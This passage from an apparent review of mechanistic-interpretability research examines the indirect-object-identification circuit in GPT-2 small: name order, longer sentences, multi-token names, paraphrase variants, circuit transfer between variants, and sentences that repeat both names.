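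The filler changed the distance between S1 and S2 and did little harm, which is strong evidence against the distance explanation. The order of the names is at most part of the explanation, because "alongside" doesn't change that order. With other replacements, the model kept 68% ("plus"), 47% ("with"), 35% (a comma), 33% ("besides") and 29% ("including").

Kissane and colleagues' suggestion that the signal depends solely on the name's position relative to "and" is too strong for their results. If it were true, replacing "and" with "plus" should have weakened the signal more than it did, unless the features respond to "plus" as they do to "and". This is possible, since one of them also responds to "or". Some of the remaining signal may also encode the order of the names.

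The result fits what the Induction heads attend to. In BABA sentences, the token after S1 is "and", so a head that attends there from S2 can pick up "and" directly. In ABBA sentences, it picks up a verb such as "went". Later heads also seem to use the signal differently in the two orders, since in BABA sentences the S-Inhibition heads partly draw attention towards the IO.

The experiment changed the output of two layers at one position and left the rest of the run on the original sentence, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-2 small does on a sentence containing "John alongside Mary". The Duplicate Token heads in layers 0 and 3 still processed the version with "and". If the whole sentence changed, those heads could also lose their signal, or other heads could compensate.

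### A simpler rule that fits every template sentence

The subject is always the last name in a template sentence, so a rule that outputs whichever of the two names did not come last is right on every sentence the program can generate. The three-step algorithm is also right on all of them, so scores on these sentences cannot be used to distinguish the two rules.

The problem also affects later studies that use the same frames. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tests circuits on an equal mix of the two orders, after removing the sentences that the model gets wrong.

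Evidence from inside the model helps a little, because it shows that GPT-2 small does detect the repeated name. In the fitted formula, 70% of the total depends on the position of S1, which the model can find only by matching the name at S2 to an earlier one. The token signal supplies the other 30% (0.99 out of 3.30). Using that signal alone would be the simplest way to follow the most-recent-name rule, since the model would send the last name to END as the one to avoid without checking for repetition.

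The circuit detects the repeated name at S2, which is always the last name in the templates. The S-Inhibition heads at END attend to S2 more than to the other names. They might do so because S2 is a repeated name, the most recent name, or the subject of the nearest verb. In the templates, all three descriptions fit the same token. Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of these heads among the things they don't understand.

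Their further experiments give mixed evidence. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 increase the logit difference by changing the keys at S2, which affect how strongly the S-Inhibition heads attend there. Because these three heads respond at least roughly to repeated tokens, repetition probably helps attract attention to S2. But the Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 3.0 appear to have the opposite effect.

Sentences where the repeated name doesn't come last would distinguish the two rules. In "After John called, John and Mary went to the store, where the clerk gave a drink to", the three-step algorithm gives "Mary" and the most-recent-name rule gives "John". Either person could have received the drink, so neither answer can be scored as correct, but the model's preference would still be informative.

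Repeating both names separates the rules in a different way. In its DoubleIO prompts, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) inserts "Mary was happy" between the two clauses. The three-step algorithm then eliminates both names, but "John" is still the most recent name, so the simpler rule gives "Mary". It also gives "Mary" in the TripleIO prompts, where "Mary" occurs three times. A model that ranks "Mary" above "John" on these prompts may have a more sophisticated way of finding the recipient, or it may be excluding the most recent name.

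### Longer sentences

The template sentences are short, and the distances between their key tokens vary little. S1 and S2 are 6 to 12 tokens apart, and S2 is at most six tokens from END. Within a template and name order, the distances are fixed because every name, place and object is one token long. A head could find the subject in "John gave a drink to" by attending to the token four places back, but this method would fail if "a drink" were changed to "a cold drink".

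Nothing suggests that the main heads are that limited. Wang and colleagues tested them on random sequences in which the two copies of each token were exactly 100 tokens apart, so the heads that passed can match over a long distance. Head 0.10, which failed, attends to repeats in ordinary web text only over a short range. The circuit may therefore lose one of its three Duplicate Token heads in a long sentence and keep the other two. However, random sequences are easy in one respect, because they contain no other people's names to compete for attention.

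The gap between S2 and END has been studied less. Wang and colleagues added words at the start, and Kissane and colleagues added words at the start and between S1 and S2, but neither experiment lengthened the final clause to something like "John, who had been there many times before, gave a drink to". The S-Inhibition heads have to attend from END back to S2 across this clause.

Longer or less regular sentences also remove some information that the usual test gives the circuit. That test replaces the other heads' outputs with averages, which keep whatever is constant within a template, such as names at tokens 2 and 4 and a new clause starting with another name at token 10. This information can't reveal the answer, but it could help the circuit's heads find the names. The circuit might therefore do worse on sentences without a template even if its own heads work normally.

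The circuit's definition is more flexible than the test. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that Wang and colleagues defined the circuit with five roles that every template shares: IO, S1, the token after S1, S2 and END. Anyone can find those roles in a longer sentence and place the 26 heads accordingly. Combining results from sentences of different lengths is the difficult part.

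Automatic methods for finding circuits often avoid the problem by ignoring position, so they include a connection between two components at every token or at none. Haklay and colleagues show that this distorts the results for IOI in GPT-2 small. A connection can help at one token and hurt at another, so its scores cancel when a method adds them across tokens. Preventing this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of sentences changed only 3.9%. A connection with small effects at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token. Ranking by the largest effect instead of the sum changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

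Their solution replaces token numbers with spans, which are stretches of text that play the same part in every sentence. For an ABBA sentence the spans are the opening word, the IO, "and", S1, the next word, the rest of the first clause, S2, the action and the final "to". The span for the rest of the clause might contain "to the store," in one sentence and a longer phrase in another. The method then works as follows:

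1. Estimate the importance of every connection in each sentence, token by token.
2. Add up the scores of all connections that run from one span to another, and average these sums over the sentences.
3. Build a circuit from the highest-scoring connections, treating each span as a single position.
4. To test the circuit on a sentence, expand each span back into its tokens, keep all the corresponding connections and ablate the rest.

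Haklay and colleagues used 500 sentences to find circuits and another 500 to test them. Circuits with spans matched the full model's top prediction about as often as circuits without positions, with far fewer connections. They had fewer even though counting each position separately gives more connections to choose from, about 593,000 on average for an ABBA sentence.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also defined the spans and assigned the tokens to them. In the best of three runs, it produced a valid division for between 92% and 99% of the IOI sentences for GPT-2 small, but poor runs went as low as 48%. When Claude also received information about which tokens mattered most to GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those with spans designed by people. This is promising for natural text, where writing spans by hand would take a long time.

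Spans still have to come in the same order in every sentence, so Haklay and colleagues analysed ABBA and BABA sentences separately. Adding up scores within a long span can also cause some of the cancellation that the method was meant to prevent. More importantly, they looked for new circuits on the original template data instead of testing the published circuit. They kept only the sentences the model answered correctly, which were 92.5% of the ABBA sentences and 87.1% of the BABA sentences. Their method provides a way to run the published circuit's 26 heads on sentences of uneven length, but they give no results for this.

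### Names of two tokens

Many names take more than one token, and the published circuit is least informative about sentences containing them. Wang and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues used only one-token names, and Haklay and colleagues reused the original data. The rest of this section is therefore a prediction based on what the circuit's heads do with one-token names, and experiments could well prove it wrong.

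Suppose the tokenizer splits two invented names, Velka and Tolmin, into "Vel" + "ka" and "Tol" + "min". Given "When Velka and Tolmin went to the store, Tolmin gave a drink to", the model should predict "Vel", and then "ka" once "Vel" has been added.

The first step to change is detecting the repetition, because S2 is now two tokens. A Duplicate Token head can match the second "Tol" to the first "Tol", and the second "min" to the first "min". An Induction head at the second "Tol" would attend to the first "min", as it usually does to help the model complete a repeated word. At the second "min" it would attend to "went", as it does for a one-token name. The evidence that the name is repeated is therefore at two positions, while the published circuit has only one S2 position.

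Different induction heads might also take part. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5, which is in the circuit, responds well to a single matching token, while head 5.1, which is not, needs at least two consecutive matching tokens. On repeated random tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the expected position rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the match got longer. In examples from real text with a longer match, replacing the earlier of the matching tokens cut head 5.1's attention from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

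In the 15 templates, the token before S1 always differs from the token before S2, so repeating a one-token name never produces a match longer than one token. Repeating "Tolmin" produces a two-token match at the name's second token. Head 5.1 could therefore start to matter for longer names, and a circuit found using one-token names like "John" would then be missing that head.

The position signal may also move between the name's two tokens, depending on the order of the names. In "Velka and Tolmin", "Tol" comes straight after "and", while in "Tolmin and Velka", "min" comes straight before it. If the features that Kissane and colleagues found require the name to be directly next to "and", the signal would be clearest at the second "Tol" in ABBA sentences and at the second "min" in BABA sentences, so the S-Inhibition heads would have to attend to a different token in each. If the features still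 work with a token in between, the heads might be able to use the same token in both.

Copying the answer is harder as well. A Name Mover raises the score of whatever token it attends to. "Mary" is a single token, but "Velka" is split into "Vel" and "ka", and the head must attend to "Vel" because attending to "ka" would raise the score of a token that can't begin the name. The three-step algorithm doesn't cover this choice because it deals only with whole names.

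Once "Vel" is in the text, the job changes. An Induction head at the new "Vel" can attend to the earlier "ka" and predict it, without needing to know who gave what to whom. The probability of the complete name combines both steps:

log P(Velka) = log P("Vel") + log P("ka" after "Vel")

Only the first term depends on the circuit's output at END. The usual logit difference would compare "Vel" with "Tol" there, which works as long as the names begin with different tokens. This measure is less clean than for single-token names, because a first token such as "Vel" can also begin other words.

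Two names that share a first token are the hardest case. If Tolva, which the tokenizer splits into "Tol" + "va", replaces Velka, both answers begin with "Tol" and the logit difference at END is always zero. The model must instead distinguish the names at the next position, after it has produced "Tol", but the published circuit has its S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers only at END.

At the new position, Induction heads would ordinarily favour the wrong answer. The text contains three earlier copies of "Tol", one followed by "va" and two followed by "min", so a simple count favours Tolmin, the subject, unless something like the S-Inhibition heads also acts there. If GPT-2 small makes many more mistakes with one kind of name than with "Mary" and "John", names that share a first token are a likely candidate.

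A first experiment could avoid spans by using only names of exactly two tokens. Sentences from the same template would then line up again, and the averages over ABC sentences would work as before. The researcher would give each token of a name its own role and try the 26 heads at either token or both. Mixing short and long names would require the method of Haklay and colleagues, which allows empty spans. "John" could then fill the span for the first token and leave the second span empty.

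## Reworded and reordered sentences

In these tests, a paraphrase changes the wording or order of a sentence but keeps the giver, the recipient and the right answer the same. Swapping the first two names in the Mary and John sentence is a paraphrase, and so is opening it with "While" instead of "When". Adding a third person changes the task, because the model then has to rule out two names instead of one. Replacing the names with labels such as "Person X" also changes the task, since the answer is no longer a name. The published circuit is supposed to explain how GPT-2 small finds the recipient, so failure on a paraphrase would count against that explanation, while failure on a different task would only show that the explanation doesn't extend to that task.

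### Seven versions of the task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built seven variants of IOI to test whether a circuit found on one would work on another. They also measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on six of the variants, using 500 sentences for each.

| Variant | Difference from the Mary and John sentence | Answer | Paraphrase? | Accuracy |
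|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | none | Mary | – | 98.8% |
| BABA | "John" comes before "Mary" in the opening | Mary | yes | 99.6% |
| Two-person | ABBA and BABA sentences mixed | Mary | yes | – |
| Passive | ends in "John was given drink by" | Mary | no | 94.8% |
| Filler | adds "Mary was talking on the phone" before the last clause | Mary | yes, but it repeats both names | 68.4% |
| Letter | "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names | Y | no | 99.8% |
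| Three-person | Mary, John and Sam go to the store; John and Mary give | Sam | no | 60.8% |

Rai and colleagues' accuracies on ABBA and BABA sentences are close to the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues got by comparing only the two names, and far above the 79.7% that GPT-2 small reaches when the IO has to be its top prediction. So Rai and colleagues probably also compared the right answer only with the wrong names in the sentence.

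They describe the passive variant as changing the syntax but keeping the giver and receiver the same, but their example reverses the roles. Mary receives the drink in "John gave a drink to" and gives it in "John was given drink by". A passive that kept the roles would end in "a drink was given by John to". The variant is still informative because the three-step algorithm ignores grammar and gives "Mary" either way. We would expect the model's 94.8% if its mechanism also depended little on the roles. However, the rule of avoiding the most recent name also gives "Mary", so this result doesn't distinguish that rule from the algorithm.

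In three-person sentences, John and Mary both occur twice, so the algorithm removes them and outputs "Sam", but the model picks Sam only 60.8% of the time. One possible reason is that the S-Inhibition heads normally handle a single repeated name at S2. Here the final clause contains two repeated names, and the heads would have to send the positions of both to END.

GPT-2 small gets 99.8% right on the letter variant, which looks as if it should be hard. Both labels start with the token "Person", and so does the blank the model has to fill. Earlier in the sentence, "Person" comes before "X" twice and before "Y" once, so an induction head that simply continued the pattern would favour "X", the wrong answer. Names that share a first token, like the invented Tolmin and Tolva, pose much the same problem, and the result on the letter variant suggests that they may be less difficult than a count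 of earlier continuations implies.

### What changes when the names swap places

BABA order is the simplest paraphrase in the table, and GPT-2 small handles it as accurately as ABBA, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the model processes both orders the same way. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, examined the model's internals on one ABBA sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", and on the same sentence with the first two names swapped to give BABA order.

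Ge and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer. For each MLP they trained a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the MLP's output from its input as a sum of a few features. Once the attention weights are fixed, an active feature's effect on the next features can be calculated by multiplying and adding. They could therefore trace the score of "Mary" backwards through the model, dropping any feature whose contribution fell below a threshold before going further back. They then traced the features behind the most important attention weights in the same way.

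The two sentences involved much the same heads, and Ge and colleagues report strong agreement with the published circuit. Seven of the ten heads they list are in that circuit: Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9, S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 8.10, Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, and Previous Token head 2.2. They classify the other three as an S-Inhibition head (7.6) and Previous Token heads (3.2 and 4.1). These results from two sentences are modest support for the claim that the same heads are involved.

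The features that these heads pass on are less alike. In the BABA sentence, where the opening is "John and Mary", the process runs as follows:

1. At "Mary", a feature marks the name as one that follows "and".
2. At the second "John", an induction feature indicates that "and" came after the first "John".
3. At the final "to", another feature uses this information to form a query for the name after "and".
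4. A Name Mover attends to "Mary", which carries the matching mark, and copies it.

The ABBA sentence can't work this way. "Mary" comes before "and", and GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so nothing stored at "Mary" can depend on the "and". Ge and colleagues found that "Mary" instead activates a feature for the first mention of a seemingly important person or thing. The features at the final "to" then direct the Name Movers to a name of that kind.

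The difference is therefore in how the Name Movers select the right name. In the BABA sentence they respond to a positive mark on "Mary", as well as to any signal that steers them away from "John". This fits the finding by Kissane and colleagues that S-Inhibition heads partly draw attention towards the IO in BABA sentences. The three-step algorithm instead finds the answer by elimination. The two accounts would give different results on a sentence such as "When John and Mary met Sam at the store, John gave a drink to". Elimination leaves both Mary and Sam, while a search for the name after "and" gives Mary.

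The ABBA route is less precise. Ge and colleagues point out that the mark on "Mary" contains no information about "and", so the route could just as well retrieve another prominent name from earlier in the text. They consider this reasonable, since that name might also be a correct answer.

Ge and colleagues go too far in claiming that completely different features make up the two circuits. They report that the features for "John", "Mary" and "and" play the same role in both, as do the features indicating that the previous token was "John". The circuits differ in the middle of the process. Ge and colleagues also leave out the part of the model's state that the autoencoders fail to reproduce, and they call their interpretation of the features non-rigorous.

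### A separate circuit for every sentence

Two sentences are too few to tell whether the difference comes from the order of the names or from something else about those sentences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, took 15 wordings with the names in both orders and traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model got right. Most other methods average over many sentences, which would hide any variation between them.

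Their method, ACC++, explains one attention weight at a time. Before a head converts its match scores into weights, the score for attending from position d to position s is

score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ are fixed by the head's weights. Each term measures one kind of match: how much of pattern uₖ is present at d, times how much of pattern vₖ is present at s. Because the residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, the score also divides exactly into contributions from each component along each direction. In outline, the tracing works like this:

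1. Start with the components that directly affect the score of the right name.
2. For a head that attends strongly from one position to another, divide its score into these contributions.
3. Rank the contributions by their effect on the attention weight, and remove the largest ones in turn until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Treat the removed contributions as the signals that caused the head to attend there, and repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote them.

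The threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of positions the head can attend to, or two and a half times what each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. At the end of the 14-token Mary and John sentence, it is about 0.18. The whole trace needs one run of the model and no replacement sentences, which avoids the usual problem of choosing replacement values. On an earlier set of IOI sentences, the circuits traced in GPT-2 small had 85 nodes and 154 connections on average.

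Franco and colleagues measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their combined connections that appeared in only one of them. A connection counted as shared only if it used the same direction in both circuits, so circuits with identical heads could still be far apart. The researchers then grouped the circuits by this distance.

GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each name order, ABBA and BABA. Within each group, the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits instead formed many small groups that followed the wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences also divided first by name order, then by language.

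The signals between heads in GPT-2 small stay much the same when "While" replaces "Then" or the people go to a garden instead of working at a house. But the two sentences that Franco and colleagues describe in detail for this model both begin with two names joined by "and" and end with one person giving something to the other. A sentence without "and" would be a harder test, because the position signal depends heavily on that word.

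Franco and colleagues then picked the most typical circuit from each group and compared the signals reaching each head. Many signals were the same in both, but those reaching Name Mover 9.9 at END pointed in roughly opposite directions for the two orders (their cosine similarity was negative). The same head therefore copies the answer in both cases, but different signals determine where it attends.

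The researchers had a language model label each of those signals from examples of text where it was strong. In the BABA sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the published S-Inhibition heads, writes the same signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 matches the two signals and attends to "Kelly". In an ABBA sentence, the IO is the first of the pair, and the labels are more general, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

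The BABA account is very close to what Ge and colleagues described two years earlier. One group decomposed the model's states with trained autoencoders and the other used only the model's own weights and activations, but both found a mark on the name after "and" and a matching signal at the end of the sentence. This agreement makes the step fairly credible. Both accounts are vague about ABBA sentences, and the labels from Franco and colleagues would fit many tokens in many sentences.

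The labels in general also call for some caution. In a second check, a language model judged whether each label fitted texts with a strong signal better than it fitted random texts. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed, but a label can do better than chance on this test without being right. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

Both studies therefore support the same-heads claim for changes of name order, and Franco and colleagues also support it for some changes of wording. Both complicate the three-step explanation, because the step described as removing the repeated name seems to involve different information in the two orders. Neither establishes sufficiency, because knowing why a head attends to "Kelly" doesn't show that the traced heads can produce the answer on their own.

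### Testing circuits on other variants

Rai and colleagues did test sufficiency, but on new circuits instead of the published one. For each of the seven variants, they searched for a circuit on 600 sentences and held back another 200 for testing. Their main search method was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It estimates how much the logit difference would change if the value passing along each connection came from an altered sentence, here usually one with a third name in place of S2. It does this by averaging gradients over several steps between the altered and original inputs, which is much faster than ablating each connection in turn.

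Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of connections, or about 1,600 of the 32,491 in GPT-2 small. Its score was the normalised one, with 1 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit. To decide whether a circuit found on variant A also works on variant B, Rai and colleagues compared it with B's own circuit on the same 200 test sentences:

shortfall = score of B's circuit on B − score of A's circuit on B

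Transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than chance variation would explain. To estimate that variation, the researchers drew two random resamples of a variant's test sentences and compared the scores of that variant's own circuit on them. They repeated this 2,000 times for each variant and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The larger of the two variants' percentiles was the limit for the shortfall. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the percentiles ranged from 0.03 to 0.10.

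They compared only variants that differ in one way, which left seven pairs. In the table, the number in brackets is the score of the test variant's own circuit.

| Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | Successful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA and BABA | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.55 (0.59) | BABA to ABBA |
| ABBA and passive | 0.49 (0.52) | 0.35 (0.59) | ABBA to passive |
| BABA and passive | 0.85 (0.52) | 0.72 (0.85) | BABA to passive |
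| Two-person and three-person | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.68 (0.73) | three-person to two-person |
| Two-person and filler | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.55 (0.73) | two-person to filler |
| Three-person and filler | 0.72 (0.56) | 0.37 (0.56) | three-person to filler |
| Two-person and letter | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) | neither |

Of the seven pairs, six transferred in only one direction, and the letter pair transferred in neither. In two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three of the 14 pairs transferred in both directions, eight in one and three in neither. The letter pair again failed in both directions.

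Rai and colleagues treat transfer failing in both directions as their strongest evidence that two variants rely on different mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, they conclude more cautiously that either one mechanism includes the other or the two are distinct but overlap. Under that interpretation, six of the seven results in GPT-2 small are compatible with a single mechanism that some variants use only in part.

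### Weak circuits or different mechanisms

The search didn't find good circuits for ABBA, passive, filler and three-person sentences, which may explain many of the failures. The scores in brackets show that these circuits reach only 0.52 to 0.59 even on the sentences they came from. The BABA circuit does much better. All its scores are below, including those for pairs that Rai and colleagues didn't count because the variants differ in more than one respect.

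| Tested on | BABA circuit | Variant's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| BABA | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two-person | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Filler | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Letter | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Passive | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Three-person | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The circuit found on active BABA sentences is closer to the full model than the home circuit on four of the other six variants, and within 0.06 of the home circuit on the remaining two. It reproduces the model's behaviour on passive sentences much better than the passive circuit does, which would be odd if passive sentences needed a different mechanism. Even the letter variant, the one pair with no transfer, looks less isolated, because that result depends on comparing it with the two-person circuit, which scores 0.56 on it. The BABA circuit scores 0.77.

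The limit for chance variation shows how much a circuit's score varies with the choice of test sentences, but not how much the circuit itself would change if the search used another 600 sentences. Rai and colleagues give one indication of the latter, reporting that circuits found on separate halves of the same variant share 58% of their combined connections. In GPT-2 small, circuits for different variants share 57% on average when order or voice changes, and 54% when a person or filler is added. These figures are close enough to 58% to give little sign of different mechanisms, although searching on half the sentences may have lowered the 58%. Only the letter circuit stands out, sharing 30% with the two-person circuit.

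The results also depend on the search method. Rai and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in GPT-2 small by ablating each connection directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients. Every variant's circuit then scored between 0.87 and 1.06 on its own sentences. The two-person and filler circuits transferred in both directions with almost no loss, so their earlier failure to transfer probably came from the gradient estimates. A simpler gradient method, without the averaging, did much worse. Six of its seven circuits scored below 0.3 on their own sentences, and some scored below zero.

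Other differences remained under direct ablation. The letter and two-person circuits still did poorly on each other's sentences, scoring 0.62 and 0.65, against 0.90 and 0.94 for those sentences' own circuits. The ABBA and passive circuits also did poorly on each other's sentences, scoring 0.60 and 0.61 against 1.02 and 0.87, although the BABA and passive circuits worked well on each other's. The two-person circuit scored 0.77 on three-person sentences, against 1.06 for the three-person circuit. The ABBA circuit scored only 0.54 on BABA sentences, against 0.94 for the BABA circuit, but the BABA circuit scored 0.93 on ABBA sentences, against 0.87 for the ABBA circuit. These are the best candidates for real differences in mechanism, and only the difference between ABBA and BABA involves a paraphrase.

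The one-way result for ABBA and BABA fits what Ge and colleagues and Franco and colleagues found in the model. An ABBA sentence never requires the model to mark the IO as the name after "and", so a search on ABBA sentences could easily miss the connections that do this. A circuit found on BABA sentences would include them, as well as the connections that both orders use. Since the two circuits contain the same number of connections, the BABA circuit must also leave out some that are in the ABBA circuit. Judging by the BABA circuit's score on ABBA sentences, those can't matter much.

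The three-person and filler results are harder to interpret because GPT-2 small gets 39% of the three-person sentences and 32% of the filler sentences wrong. Rai and colleagues warn that a lower score may then reflect the difficulty of the variant rather than a change in mechanism. The normalised score can also become unstable when the model barely prefers the right name.

### What transfer says about the 26 heads

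All of these scores come from circuits that Rai and colleagues found themselves, so they don't show whether the published circuit is sufficient. The new circuits are made of individual connections that apply at every token position, and they can leave out connections to and from the MLPs. The published circuit is made of whole heads at particular positions, and the usual test leaves every MLP running. A new circuit could therefore fail on passive sentences because it lacks a connection through an MLP, and that failure would not be evidence against the 26 heads.

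The low transfer scores show that a search returns different circuits, of very different quality, depending on the wording of its sentences. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any circuit found on a single family of sentences, including the published one, but it isn't evidence that the published circuit stops working on a paraphrase. To test that directly, one would keep the 26 heads active at the corresponding positions in, for example, "a drink was given by John to", and ablate all the others with averages from matching sentences about three people.

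A circuit can also combine two mechanisms without its scores revealing it. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mix of IOI sentences and repeated lists of names, where GPT-2 small has to continue the list. A circuit found on the lists alone scored −0.47 on IOI, so the two tasks need different connections. Yet the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks, about the same as the circuits found on each task separately. Wang and colleagues measured their 87% on a mix of ABBA and BABA sentences, so it is compatible with two partly different mechanisms that share most of their heads.

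A search on mixed sentences can also favour one kind over the other. The two-person circuit, which Rai and colleagues found on both orders together, scores 0.76 on BABA sentences and only 0.40 on ABBA sentences. With direct ablation, it scores 0.95 and 0.57. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit was also less faithful on ABBA than on BABA sentences. Wang and colleagues found that circuit by hand and with a different method, so the cause may differ. Still, this difference is lost in the published circuit's average, and GPT-2 small itself is almost equally accurate on the two orders.

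## Sentences in which both names are repeated

The three-step algorithm finds the answer by elimination, so it needs a name that occurs only once. Every template sentence has one, but a short remark about the indirect object (IO) can repeat that name. For example, if "Mary was happy" is added between the two clauses of the Mary and John sentence, both names occur twice, so the algorithm removes them both and has nothing to output. The remark doesn't change who gives the drink to whom, and a human reader would still expect Mary to get it.

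The published circuit includes its duplicate-detecting heads only at S2, because template sentences repeat a name only there. When both names are repeated, the second "Mary" (IO2) is also a repeat, and the full model runs the same heads there.

### An attack based on the circuit

Wang and colleagues were the first to try such passages, to see whether their understanding of the circuit could help them make the model fail. Between the opening and the final clause, they inserted one of five short sentences about the IO that were irrelevant to the rest of the passage, such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was tired". In one passage, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and the model then has to name the person who gets a bottle of milk from John.

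Any extra sentence might confuse the model, so they also built a control set in which the extra sentence was about the subject (S), as in "John had a good day". In those passages "John" occurs three times and "Mary" once.

| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of IO | S preferred to IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
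| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra mention of the indirect object removed about two thirds of the logit difference, and the odds in favour of the right name fell from about 35:1 to between 3:1 and 4:1. The extra mention of the subject didn't reduce the logit difference and may have increased it slightly, so the length of the passage didn't cause the drop.

In another passage, David and Elizabeth are working at a school, David has a good day, and Elizabeth then decides to give someone a bone. A reader who ran it through the model got a probability of 8.1% for "Elizabeth", the wrong answer. That probability fell to 2.6% when the middle sentence was about Elizabeth instead.

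The averages fit a general weakening of the model's preference better than a collapse on a few odd passages. If the logit differences are normally distributed, a mean of 3.55 with 0.7% of cases below zero implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. The same calculation gives about 1.7 for the passages with an extra IO. The whole distribution would then have shifted down by 2.3 and widened only slightly. However, a mean and a percentage aren't enough to confirm that the differences are normally distributed.

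The control does not rule out that any other name at the start of a sentence might draw some of the S-Inhibition heads' attention away from S2. In the control passages the other name is also "John", so attention to it still helps suppress "John". A better control would mention a third person, as in "Sam had a good day". If that also lowered the logit difference a lot, the cause would be competition between names and not the repetition of "Mary".

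Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the IO as well as to S2. They left this pattern unexplained because it occurs in neither the template sentences nor the ABC sentences. They also conceded that someone could have found these passages without knowing about the circuit, given enough effort, which limits how strongly the attack supports the circuit.

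### What the algorithm predicts

Wang and colleagues' result can count for or against the algorithm, depending on what one expected. They expected the model to have trouble with these sentences because it relies on detecting duplicates, and it did. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues start from the same three steps but reach the opposite conclusion, because the algorithm should fail on these sentences, yet GPT-2 small usually picks the right name.

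When both names are repeated, the algorithm has no output, so it predicts a logit difference only with an added assumption. The natural one is that the model treats both names equally and picks each half the time. With an extra mention of the IO, the model picks the subject in 23.4% of passages, which is far more often than on the templates but less than half as often as this assumption implies. Neither the algorithm with this assumption nor a rule that ignores repetition gives a result close to 23.4%.

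An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong relies on the same assumption about a tie, but its second mention is much less prominent. It compares passages such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with versions that replace "Mary Park" with "Cedar Park". If repetition alone removed a name, "Mary Park" should weaken "Mary" about as much as the second "John" weakens "John". Over 128 matched pairs, made from eight templates and 16 pairs of names, "Mary Park" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average (p = 0.0024). The model's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one passage.

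The fall is a tenth of what Wang and colleagues' extra sentences caused, although the model clearly detected the repetition. The Duplicate Token heads at the "Mary" of "Mary Park" gave the earlier "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.53 to 0.57, compared with almost nothing at "Cedar". The S-Inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to S2. One did not change, while two others moved some attention to the park's name but still attended more to S2 on average.

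So a head can mark a name as repeated without much effect on the answer. In the published circuit, the mark matters only if the S-Inhibition heads attend to it. "Mary" in "Mary had a good day" is a person, starts a sentence and comes just before a verb, like the "John" in "John gave", whereas "Mary" in "Mary Park" is part of a place name. This difference could explain why one extra mention does ten times as much damage as the other. However, the two experiments used different templates, and the person who ran the second did no patching and asked readers whether the test had represented the original hypothesis correctly.

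The question is fair because Wang and colleagues also worded the rule as avoiding the subject of the last clause, and under that wording a second "Mary" should make no difference. One reader argued online that removing duplicates is the wrong heuristic and that the correct reasoning depends on English usage. If John were the recipient, the sentence would normally say that he gave himself a drink, which leaves Mary. That reasoning also gives "Mary" however many times her name appears.

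The table compares these rules, a cruder rule that avoids the most recent name, and a rule that removes the most frequent name.

| Rule | Extra S | IO and S both twice | IO three times, S twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every repeated name | Mary | no answer | no answer |
| Remove the most frequent name | Mary | tie | John |
| Avoid the most recent name | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Avoid the subject of the last clause | Mary | Mary | Mary |

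On average, GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" in all three columns. The last column counts against the frequency rule, which would otherwise be an easy fix for the algorithm. The bottom two rules always give the model's preferred name, but they don't explain why an extra "Mary" weakens that preference so much.

A graded version of elimination does better and fits both experiments. In this version, each repeated name becomes less likely as the answer in proportion to how much the S-Inhibition heads attend to its latest mention. An extra "Mary" then makes "Mary" less likely without ruling it out, and the model still prefers it as long as most of the attention goes to S2. This is close to what the heads do. However, the prediction now depends on why the S-Inhibition heads attend more to S2, which is still unexplained, so the cruder rules become possible explanations of the heads' attention instead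 of the model's answer.

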